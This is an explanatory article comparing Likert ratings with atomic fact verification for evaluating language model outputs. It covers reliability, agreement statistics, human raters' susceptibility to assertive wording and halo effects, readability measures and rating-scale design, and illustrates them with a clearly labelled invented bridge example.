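# Likert ratings and atomic fact verification for evaluating language model outputs

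## What the two methods are and what they measure

Likert ratings and atomic fact verification are two common ways to evaluate text generated by a language model. For a Likert rating, a rater reads the whole text and scores it on some property, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy. For atomic fact verification, an evaluator splits the text into short statements, checks each against a source, and reports the share that the source supports. A person or another language model can do either task.

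Atomic fact verification takes much more effort than a Likert rating, which takes little longer than reading the text. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had people split short biographies by three commercial models into separate facts and check them against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged roughly 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 facts, depending on the model, and the work cost about $4 per text.

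### An invented example

Suppose a user asks a model about the Ostrey Bridge, which does not exist. The model replies:

The Ostrey Bridge is a steel arch bridge over the River Senn. Clara Venn designed the bridge, which opened in 1931 and cost £240,000 to build. It is 310 metres long and carries two lanes of road traffic and a footpath.

An equally fictional local history has this passage:

The Ostrey Bridge takes the coast road over the River Senn. Clara Venn designed the steel arch bridge, and it opened to traffic in May 1934 after three years of construction. It is 310 metres long and has two lanes for vehicles and a footpath on the seaward side.

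A rater who sees only the answer could easily give it a 4 or a 5 for accuracy, because it is clear, specific and confident. Atomic fact verification splits the answer into eight statements and checks each one against the passage.

| | Statement | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Ostrey Bridge is a steel arch bridge. | Yes |
| 2 | The Ostrey Bridge crosses the River Senn. | Yes |
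| 3 | Clara Venn designed the Ostrey Bridge. | Yes |
| 4 | The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931. | No: the passage has 1934 |
| 5 | The Ostrey Bridge cost £240,000 to build. | No: the passage contains no cost |
| 6 | The Ostrey Bridge is 310 metres long. | Yes |
| 7 | The Ostrey Bridge carries two lanes of road traffic. | Yes |
| 8 | The Ostrey Bridge carries a footpath. | Yes |

The passage supports six of the eight claims, or 75 percent. It contradicts the opening year, 1931, which is about when construction began. It does not give the cost, so that figure could be right or wrong.

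### Likert ratings

Rensis Likert proposed his technique in 1932 to measure attitudes. A respondent reads several statements on one topic and marks how far they agree with each, and the researcher uses the sum of the marks as the measurement. *Likert Scales* (Ferrando, Morales-Vives and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single item is not a Likert scale, and neither is the row of answer options beside it. A readability scale in Likert's sense might include "I understood every sentence at first reading", "The sentences come in a sensible order" and several more statements, and would report the sum.

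People who evaluate language models mostly use "Likert rating" loosely, to mean a single score on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, that a rater gives to a whole text for one property. The judgement is holistic, meaning that the rater does not split the text into parts and judge each one.

The loose usage matters because a single score keeps noise that would partly cancel out over several items. Ferrando and colleagues attribute each response partly to the property under study and partly to quirks in the item and error. In their account, the strength of a respondent's impression falls on a continuous line, which thresholds divide into categories, so a five-point scale has four thresholds. The thresholds may not be evenly spaced, and the step from 4 to 5 may be much larger than the step from 2 to 3.

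Two raters can have the same impression of the bridge answer and still score it differently because their thresholds differ. Rater severity is the tendency to score lower than other raters whatever the text, and centrality is the tendency to use only the middle of the scale.

### Atomic claims and the Pyramid method

Checking a text piece by piece comes from research on automatic summaries. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004 to make judgements of a summary's content less subjective and easier to reproduce. *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's two steps. Experts first break a reference summary, which serves as the standard, into "semantic content units", each smaller than a sentence. Annotators then mark each unit as present or absent in the summary being tested. Experts extract the units only once per dataset, and evaluators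 can reuse them for every system they test.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, made the units smaller, building each around one elementary fact plus the minimum of context. They reasoned that an annotator who only has to find one fact in one text can answer yes or no more objectively than someone weighing a whole summary. They conceded that it may be impossible to give a practical definition of an atomic fact. Zhang and colleagues objected that if nobody can define the unit, annotators will put different amounts into it. They also found the units too coarse. A summary stating that a vaccine took 30 years to develop gets no credit for the unit "British firm developed the vaccine", although it is right that someone developed the vaccine. They instead wrote question-and-answer pairs for each verb in the reference, which produced 17 pairs per summary where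 the earlier scheme had 11 units.

Min and colleagues adapted the idea to text that has no reference answer. The Pyramid method takes its units from the reference and scores the share of them that appear in the text under test. This measures recall, or how much of the expected content is present. Their own measure, FActScore, takes its units from the model's text and scores the share of them that a source supports, which measures precision. A one-line answer stating only that the Ostrey Bridge crosses the River Senn would have a precision of 100 percent, even though it would tell the reader little.

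An atomic claim is a short statement carrying one piece of information that can be checked on its own. Many papers call this an "atomic fact", even though the claim may be false. Decomposition means splitting a text into atomic claims. The knowledge source is the document, encyclopedia or web search that a verifier, either a person or a model, uses to check each claim. Factual precision is the share of a text's atomic claims that the knowledge source supports, which is 75 percent for the bridge answer.

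### Readability, truth and faithfulness

Evaluators have never agreed on names for the qualities they score. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a 2022 survey of evaluation practice, cites an earlier study of 165 papers on text generation. Those papers scored text on 204 named qualities, which the study reduced to 71 distinct ones. Words like "accuracy" and "quality" combine at least three properties that can vary independently.

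Readability is how easily a reader can follow the text. Truth is whether its claims match the world, and faithfulness is whether they match a supplied source. The bridge answer reads well but is unfaithful to the passage in two places. Whether it is also untrue in those places depends on facts outside the passage. The bridge may have cost £240,000. If the local historian misread a date and the bridge did open in 1931, the answer would be true on that point but still unfaithful.

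This happens with real sources too. Min and colleagues looked at 30 claims by PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine attached, that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. In seven cases, Wikipedia lacked information one would expect it to include if the claim were true, such as an actor's donations to charity. In one case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong, and in three the annotators had made a mistake. Min and colleagues therefore define their score relative to a source that users trust and make no claim about truth in general. A claim check measures faithfulness to the source, and it is evidence about truth only as far as the source is correct and complete.

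Atomic fact verification cannot measure readability, because turning the bridge answer into a table of eight rows removes the sentences whose flow a reader might judge. A rater can score any property that can be put into a question, though the score may not measure that property.

### Validity and reliability

Validity is whether a score measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to tests of language models and traces it to psychological testing, where researchers study things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Reliability is whether repeated or independent judgements of the same text agree.

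Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tie the two ideas to two kinds of error. Random error fluctuates from one occasion to the next and averages out over many. Systematic error pushes scores the same way each time. For random error they use the classical model X = T + E, where X is the observed score, T the true score and E an error that varies around zero. Reliability is then the share of the variance in X that comes from T:

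reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

If two models score 0.39 and 0.42 on an unreliable measure, the difference may be entirely random error. Using more raters or more texts reduces this error, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the raters share.

Suppose three raters score two answers for accuracy without opening a source. One is the bridge answer, and the other is a clumsy paragraph with grammatical mistakes in which every claim has support. All three raters give the bridge answer 5 and the clumsy one 2. They agree perfectly, so the scores are reliable by any standard measure, but the less accurate answer has the higher score because the raters have in effect scored the prose. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, make the general point that agreement is necessary for validity but does not prove it, using the example of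 witnesses to an event, who may share a prejudice and so agree on something false.

A gold label exposed the raters in this case. Gold labels are judgements treated as correct, against which an evaluator scores other judgements. They are also measurements that somebody made, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that wide use of a set of labels does not show that anyone validated it. Xiao and colleagues describe a check that needs no gold label. Scores for the same quality from different raters should correlate strongly, and scores for different qualities from the same rater should correlate much less. If a rater's accuracy scores rise and fall with their readability scores, the accuracy scores may be measuring readability instead.

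Low reliability also limits how strongly two measures can correlate. Xiao and colleagues note that the correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities. If a set of ratings has a reliability of 0.5 and a set of claim scores has a reliability of 0.8, their correlation can be at most about 0.63, even if both measure the same thing. A modest correlation between ratings and claim checks is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things.

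Wallach and colleagues recommend that evaluators settle what a concept means before they build an instrument to measure it, because otherwise the choices about meaning stay hidden in the instrument. With a bare 1-to-5 accuracy scale, for example, each rater decides privately whether a wrong opening year is worse than an invented cost. A claim check makes the definition explicit by defining accuracy as the share of claims that the source supports. An explicit definition can still be the wrong one, and many readers would object that this one gives the footpath as much weight as the opening year. Careful written guidelines can make a rating scale explicit as well.

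### How to read agreement figures

Studies of both methods report agreement in one of three forms. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two judges gave the same label. Cohen's kappa is the agreement the judges reached beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have reached beyond chance, so that 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha reads on the same 0-to-1 range but starts from disagreement, and it copes with any number of raters, with missing scores and with ordered scales, on which a 1 against a 5 is a worse mismatch than a 4 against a 5. In symbols, with A for agreement, D for disagreement, and subscripts for observed and expected by chance:

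kappa = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

Correcting for chance can make agreement look much weaker. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into two categories and agree on 70. Given how often each person used each category, chance alone would produce agreement on 54, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. The problem is worse when most items fall into one category. If two verifiers each marked 95 percent of claims as supported at random, they would agree 90.5 percent of the time, so a raw agreement of 90 percent between real verifiers who also marked 95 percent as supported would be slightly below chance. Readers of a claim-checking study in which most claims pass therefore need a corrected figure to judge agreement.

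Alpha can also mislead, because its value depends on how the analyst counts near misses. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) calculates alpha three ways from the same small table of scores by four observers. Alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts the same, 0.815 if the scores are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

### Three differences in one comparison

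Liu and colleagues measured agreement (alpha) of about 0.75 for their yes-or-no checks of single facts. They cite an average of 0.49 among crowd workers for SummEval, an older collection in which people scored summaries on several qualities. A comparison like this cannot show whether splitting the text into facts caused the gap, because a typical claim check differs from a typical rating in three respects at once.

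One difference between the methods is the number of answer categories. A rater chooses among five, for example, and a verifier between two (or three, since the annotators in Min and colleagues could also mark a fact as irrelevant). Two people answering at random agree half the time with two categories and a fifth of the time with five. An evaluator could change only the number of categories by asking for a yes or no on the whole bridge answer, but the result would be coarser. If a yes requires every piece of information to have support, a text with two thirds of its facts right gets the same zero as a text with a tenth right.

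The two methods also differ in the size of the unit they judge. Even a sentence can be too large for one verdict. Min and colleagues found that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Smaller units also give more judgements per text, and an average of eight judgements tends to have less random error than a single one. Likert's original method, which summed ratings of several items, had the same advantage over today's single score. But Likert's items all reflect one attitude, whereas a bridge's length doesn't indicate the year it opened. An evaluator could change only the unit size by having raters score each of the eight claims from 1 to 5.

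The methods also differ in their use of evidence. A verifier has to consult a source, while a rater often works from memory and impression. A rater who has the local history at hand, but still scores the whole answer on a five-point scale, has a fair chance of noticing that the bridge did not open in 1934. For an obscure subject, access to evidence may matter more than the differences in scale and unit combined, at least for validity, because a rater who doesn't know when a bridge opened can't learn it from a different scale or unit.

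There is some reason to doubt that small units alone explain the high agreement. Zhang and colleagues used 17 question-and-answer pairs per summary and reached an alpha of 0.74, about the same as Liu and colleagues reached with 11 larger units on the same set of news articles. The comparison is rough, because the two studies tested different systems and Zhang and colleagues had people judge only 50 articles. RealSumm, an older collection that also used content units and yes-or-no checks, had an alpha of 0.66.

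## Whether people can rate readability and truthfulness on a scale

A rater can judge the readability of the bridge answer from the answer alone, because they notice when they have to read a sentence twice. But a model can write "opened in 1931" as fluently as "opened in 1934", so to judge truthfulness, a rater who has never heard of the bridge must either look up the year or guess from cues such as confident wording and precise figures.

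The contrast isn't absolute. A rater doesn't need a source to spot a text that contradicts itself, and an expert may already know the facts. Readability also depends on the reader. A nurse and an accountant may disagree about how readable a summary of a drug trial is, and each may be right about their own reading. But if the argument broadly holds, truth scores from raters who don't check the facts should vary with the visible features of a text, and giving raters a source should help. Raters with similar backgrounds should also roughly agree about readability. There is good evidence for the first prediction, but a source helps less than expected, and agreement about readability can be very low.

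### Ten kinds of error in 900 texts

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which properties of a text affect the score people give it. They collected 900 texts: product descriptions, answers to how-to questions and summaries of news articles. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowd workers marked each text yes or no for ten kinds of error. Another group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

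The errors were harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting like a person (for example by offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. AC1 corrects for chance but, unlike kappa, can stay high when nearly every item gets the same label, so these figures are not comparable with kappas or alphas. Hosking and colleagues attribute the gap to effort, since people can easily see a refusal but have to check a fact. They had dropped ease of understanding from their list as too subjective, so we can't tell from these figures whether people agree more about readability than about truth.

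To estimate how much each kind of error affected the overall score, they fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the score from a weighted sum of the errors:

score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Each e is 1 if the text contains that error and 0 otherwise, and each w is the expected drop in score when the error is present. Lasso penalises large weights, so errors that add little to the prediction end up with a weight of zero. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentation of the request had much smaller ones. The four errors with zero weight were also the rarest, so the result does not mean that raters are indifferent to errors such as harmful content.

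Factual errors may have received a small weight because raters noticed but forgave them, or because raters didn't notice them. The second explanation is plausible because the people who scored overall quality weren't told to look anything up. The regression also relied on other crowd workers to identify which texts contained factual errors. If those workers missed many, the weight would be too small regardless of what the raters cared about.

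In another test, one response in some pairs answered a different prompt. Annotators scored the misplaced response lower more than 97 percent of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. Answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a response's facts less true, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced responses, but their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse.

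Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression of something influences judgements of its separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators decided early that a response was bad and then expected it to contain errors. Some annotators may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question", but under either explanation the factuality marks partly measured something other than factual accuracy.

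Looking for particular errors also changed what workers meant by quality. The workers who marked errors gave an overall score too, and their scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the scores of people who rated only quality.

### The effect of assertive wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to write in either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one, and collected 1,500 texts. Other versions used simple or complex language, and a baseline version had no such instruction. Because an instruction about tone might also change how many errors a text contains, the researchers annotated a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

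| Wording | Factual error, crowd | Factual error, researchers | Misrepresents request, crowd | Misrepresents request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd ranked the three versions for accuracy in the opposite order to the researchers, so a developer who relied on the crowd would have chosen the assertive version, which was the least accurate by the researchers' count. The crowd marked factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious texts, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones.

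Some of this evidence is weak. If the 300 texts were spread evenly over the five versions, the researchers read about 60 of each, and the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent is about seven texts. The difference between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also affected length as well as tone, and the cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

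Complex language had less effect. Crowd workers marked factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex texts, while the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. Raters gave higher quality scores to texts that other people had rated as more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers sounded more assertive.

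*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how the wording of a model's explanation affects people's judgments of its accuracy. The 301 participants read a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question, along with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They tended to overestimate accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates rose when the explanations were changed to sound more confident or to be longer, even though longer explanations did not come with more accurate answers.

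Confident wording can still be a useful cue. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the probability that the model assigned to its answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Why a shorter scale would not solve the problem

In both of Hosking and colleagues' experiments, annotators judged the factuality of each whole text with a yes or no, so the number of points on the scale cannot explain the missed errors. Lack of access to evidence cannot explain them either, because the crowd workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

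Workers probably had too little time to check the texts carefully, so skimming for an overall impression was a sensible response to the task. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for marking every kind of error in a pair of texts, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. Min and colleagues paid several times as much to have one short biography split into separate facts and checked.

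The marks for misrepresenting the request support this explanation. Workers could often judge these errors without outside knowledge, because the prompt included the news article or product details. At baseline the crowd still found them at only a third of the researchers' rate, and assertive wording widened the gap, just as it did for factual errors. Lacking a source is therefore only part of the reason people cannot rate truth. They also miss errors when they have the source but comparing it with the text takes effort.

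### Newer models and the appearance of completeness

Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023, and newer ones write longer and more polished answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic researchers evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat. In the first two rounds, they scored criteria such as correctness, depth and relevance on five-point scales. They tended to give higher scores to answers that were longer, had more references or looked complete, even when the references were irrelevant or did not exist.

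Oliveira and colleagues report that evaluators rarely noted misplaced information. In one example, a prompt asked for a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with travel possible only in mid-May. Le Chat suggested three blossom festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that the trees would have finished flowering. The three evaluators also disagreed about the relevance of an answer about a train journey, giving it the lowest, middle and highest possible scores.

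The evaluators also confused the criteria with one another. Their comments under correctness were sometimes about depth, bias or whether the information was up to date, and their comments under relevance were sometimes about consistency. One evaluator complained that an answer was too brief to justify its data, although the analysts considered it clear and complete. In a third round, the evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about errors, but they still overlooked some errors and disagreed about the reasons for their verdicts.

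This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment because it covers three evaluators and 23 prompts, and the analysts who interpreted the scores belonged to the same research team. But it shows that people with academic training can make the same mistakes as hurried crowd workers.

Members of the public can misjudge the accuracy of medical answers. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

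### Truthfulness scales for single statements

Researchers who study misinformation also use truthfulness scales, usually for short statements by politicians. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) had 200 crowd workers judge 180 statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated. Ten workers judged each statement, using a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' sites, and each had to submit the web page they based their verdict on. They scored overall truthfulness and seven narrower qualities, including correctness, comprehensibility and the speaker's trustworthiness, on five-point scales.

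Individual workers barely agreed with one another. Alpha was between 0.02 and 0.08 across the qualities they rated. Even so, the average score for truthfulness rose with the fact-checkers' verdicts. Both results can hold because random error averages out. If a single rating has reliability r, the mean of k independent ratings has a higher one:

reliability of the mean = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If we use alpha as a rough estimate of r, the mean of ten ratings has a reliability of only about 0.17 to 0.47. But each level of the fact-checkers' scales contained 20 statements, so pooling them removes more of the noise. Ratings like these can show that one group of texts is more truthful than another, but they are a poor guide to any single text.

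Averaging did not remove the workers' shared bias towards agreeing with statements. Since the set was balanced between true and false statements, they must have agreed with many false ones. Soprano and colleagues suggest that the agree-or-disagree scale may have contributed to this bias. They also describe an earlier study of the same statements that found similar agreement on scales with three, six and a hundred levels.

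The halo effect was limited here, since workers did not simply treat clear statements as true. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was only about 0.3 between their ratings of comprehensibility and overall truthfulness. It was about 0.6 between their ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and overall truthfulness. Workers may have judged statements by who made them, or decided whom to trust after checking the statements.

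*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) draws on a series of such studies and concludes that non-experts' judgements often align with those of experts and improve over time. However, these tasks are more like checking a claim than rating a chatbot's answer, because the worker judges one statement, has a search tool, and must supply evidence.

### Rating faithfulness with the source on the page

Raters can score a summary's faithfulness to a document they are given without outside knowledge. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) asked three evaluators with graduate training to compare news summaries with their source articles. The evaluators scored 50 summaries before and after an automatic system tried to correct them. Average factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5, while readability barely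 changed, from 4.31 to 4.27.

The evaluators appear to have rated the two properties separately, but their scores are weak evidence that trained people can rate faithfulness accurately. In the wider test, the system changed only a small fraction of the summaries. An average rise of 0.36 over 50 summaries is 18 points in total, and no summary can gain more than four. Unless at least five summaries rose from the bottom of the scale to the top, or more made smaller gains, the evaluators must have given different scores to identical texts.

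Larger collections of human judgements reveal a different problem. Researchers usually define a faithful summary as one in which the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply that rule when they give a summary a single label. They had five language models mark each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), and combined the marks in two ways:

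strict score = min(s₁, …, sₙ)

average score = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

A three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence gets a strict score of 0 and an average score of 0.67. Average scores correlated better with human labels than strict scores did for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two. People seemed to accept summaries that were mostly right. The differences were often small, and some benchmarks used yes-or-no labels converted from more detailed annotations, which could explain part of the pattern.

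In one benchmark, 40 percent of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained at least one sentence that all five models marked as unfaithful. An annotator reviewed 28 such sentences and confirmed that 22 were unfaithful. In another benchmark, of CNN and Daily Mail news summaries, all five models flagged only 2 percent of the summaries labelled faithful, so how often this happens depends heavily on the material.

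This habit of averaging does less harm on a five-point scale, because a 4 describes a mostly faithful summary reasonably well. But neither a 4 nor a yes guarantees that the summary contains no errors.

A source also helps only if the rater reads it. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes an attempt to have crowd workers evaluate summaries of long inputs, which cost almost £800. Only 24 percent of the workers passed an attention check designed to be simple, and the researchers concluded that crowd workers are unsuited to tasks that combine long inputs with potentially subjective judgements.

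Evidence can also make people overconfident. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared people who judged claims unaided with people who had retrieved passages or a model's explanation. Those without help were mostly guessing and reported low confidence. Those with help were often confident even when they were wrong, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

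### How good readability ratings are

Raters can judge readability from the text alone, but their scores may still be unreliable. In Soprano and colleagues' study, workers agreed no better about comprehensibility than about truth, with alpha below 0.1 for both. Single political statements may differ little in how easy they are to understand, which would keep reliability low even when raters are careful. Longer texts that range from clear to confusing should give higher agreement.

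Readability formulas might seem to offer a more objective alternative. The most popular one in research on plain-language summaries is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The formula does not measure meaning or word order, so shuffling the words within every sentence of the bridge answer would not change its grade.

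*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with human ratings of reading ease, from 1 to 5, for 60 summaries of scientific papers. Six formulas had correlations below 0.3 with the human ratings, including Flesch-Kincaid at 0.16. People gave one summary about a lung condition an average of 4.05, although most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The summary used the long technical term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that it was a very serious lung disease.

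The ratings were not pure noise, although faults in them could still explain a low correlation. The best of five language models reached a correlation of 0.56 with them, which, under the ceiling that Xiao and colleagues describe, requires the averaged ratings to have a reliability of at least 0.31. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared metrics with human judgements on five datasets and also found that language models did better than most other methods. The correlations for a model given no examples ranged from 0.49 to 0.73 in absolute value.

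A readability score may agree with human ratings without measuring how easily people read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compared readability scores with eye movements, such as how long readers looked at words and how often they went back. The correlations were mostly low, both for traditional formulas and for methods based on language models. The study did not test human ratings in the same way. Readers' opinions may differ from their eye movements, and someone can find a text easy and still misunderstand it. An evaluator who cares about comprehension can also ask readers questions about the content.

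### Perceived and actual truth

A truthfulness rating from someone who has not checked the facts measures how true the text seems, which is what some researchers want to know. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two people rate 180 short texts that models had written when asked for misleading narratives. The raters scored how trustworthy each claim would feel to an average reader, from 1 to 5.

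The two raters averaged 3.53 and 2.75 on the same texts and gave identical scores to 46 percent of them. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, was 0.393. One rater was more severe, but that explains only part of the disagreement. Their rank correlation, which ignores differences in severity, was only 0.44, so they also disagreed about which texts seemed more trustworthy. When two annotators instead chose the more trustworthy text in each of 200 pairs, they agreed on 87 percent of the pairs. A severe rater is equally severe towards both texts in a pair, so severity doesn't affect the choice. The two tasks used different texts, so the comparison between them is rough.

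Kanaan and colleagues checked the facts separately, in 150 texts from the same collection that had passed an automatic credibility filter. Annotators classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, eight as misleading and none as verifiably false. The trustworthiness ratings for texts that had passed the filter still had a standard deviation of 1.28 on the five-point scale, and little of that spread can have come from raters detecting falsehoods.

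Ratings of perceived truthfulness are useful for studying what readers will believe. A researcher studying fraud needs to know how convincing a false message is, and a hospital considering a chatbot needs to know whether patients would notice its mistakes. Developers can use these ratings to test whether a model's hedges make readers more cautious, as Steyvers and colleagues did. The raters should resemble the intended readers and look things up only if those readers would, because a rater who has checked the facts can't show how the text seems to someone who hasn't.

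Ratings of perceived truthfulness are most informative alongside a fact check. If readers rate the bridge answer 5 for believability, and a claim check finds no support for the opening year or the cost, the evaluator learns that the answer contains two unsupported claims and that readers are unlikely to question them.

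## How to design and collect ratings

What the evaluator asks, and how, partly determines whether a rating measures accuracy, believability or something else. The evaluator has to choose a property to rate, a scale and a way of showing the texts, and recruit enough raters.

### Defining the property

Raters may not score the intended property even when they have a written definition. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people judge the honesty and comprehensibility of eight answers that models had written from a short passage about audio testing. Each property had four narrower criteria. In interviews, participants described criteria such as readability and fluency as overlapping, and 45 percent had trouble deciding whether a text was honest. These participants felt they would need to know the author's intent, although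 the written definition covered only correctness, relevance, completeness and adherence to the passage.

The definition of relevance was also faulty, because it concerned how well the passage, rather than the answer, fitted the question. All eight answers came from the same passage and question, so by that definition they should have had equal scores. But their averages on a five-point scale ranged from 1.0 to 4.4, so participants evidently used their own idea of relevance.

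*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. Because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering, the paper rates informativeness separately. The most truthful model it tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 percent of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21 percent.

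A short pilot can expose a bad definition before it affects the data. Popp and colleagues had tested their questionnaires over several rounds, but participants still often needed a supervisor to explain the task. Participants also rarely used the comment boxes unless reminded, so a pilot should include a conversation with each rater.

### The number of points

Research on human raters has not settled how many points a scale should have. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) cites studies in which more points improved consistency and others in which very fine scales reduced it. Raters can find two points too few. Two of the five people who gave yes-or-no answers in the study by Popp and colleagues wanted options such as "partly true".

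Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) compared four ways of rating factual consistency in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. They took 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and had four models summarise each article. Crowd workers read each article and judged how consistent the summaries were with it. Some used a 5-point scale, some used a 10-point scale, and others used best-worst scaling, which means picking the most and least consistent of the four summaries. In a variant, workers also scored the gap between their two choices from 1 to 3.

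The table gives alpha for individual summaries and split-half reliability for models. To calculate split-half reliability, the researchers divided the judgements into two groups and correlated the models' scores across the two groups.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail, alpha | CNN/DailyMail, split-half | XSum, alpha | XSum, split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point rating | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
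| 10-point rating | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst scaling with gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The ten-point scale did modestly better than the five-point scale in all four columns. Each split-half figure depends on only four pairs of averages, one per model, so small differences between these figures mean little.

Other evidence suggests that the range of the scale hardly affects the reliability of careful human raters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The reliability of their average scores was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively. The students could use fractions on every scale, so the result applies to the range of the scale rather than the number of categories.

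### Labels for the points

The numbers on a scale can change how people interpret it. Jo and colleagues describe a 1991 survey experiment that used the same words at the two ends of a scale but numbered it either from 0 to 10 or from −5 to 5. People chose the lower half less often when the scale ran from −5 to 5, because they took the negative numbers to mean the opposite of the property being rated rather than its absence. A scale for accuracy should therefore start at 0 or 1.

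Lin and colleagues rated answers themselves, choosing from 13 verbal labels instead of numbers. Each label had a score between 0 and 1 that they had fixed before evaluating any answers. "Mostly true" was worth 0.9, "qualified truth" 0.8, "contradiction" 0.49 and "mixed true/false" 0.1. They did not know which model had written an answer, and they consulted a reliable source where appropriate. For their main results they counted scores of 0.5 or more as true, so a disagreement between "true" and "mostly true" did not affect those results.

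This method falls between a bare rating and a claim check. The rater still judges the answer as a whole, but the label records a reason for the judgement, and each kind of fault carries the same penalty for every rater. Anyone who disagrees with the penalties can change them and recalculate the scores without asking the raters again.

The labels suit short answers best. About 80 percent of the answers that Lin and colleagues evaluated closely matched a reference answer that already had a source. The bridge answer, with six supported claims out of eight, would be harder to label. One rater might call it "mostly true" (0.9) and another "mixed true/false" (0.1). Lin and colleagues did not test whether raters agree with each other more when they use these labels than when they use a numerical scale.

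### Showing texts alone or together

A rater who sees one text at a time has to remember what a 3 looked like an hour ago. Comparing texts side by side removes that difficulty, but comparing every possible pair takes a lot of work. Best-worst scaling needs fewer judgements. If a rater sees answers A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, those two choices settle five of the six pairs and leave only B against C open. A simple score for each text is:

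score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

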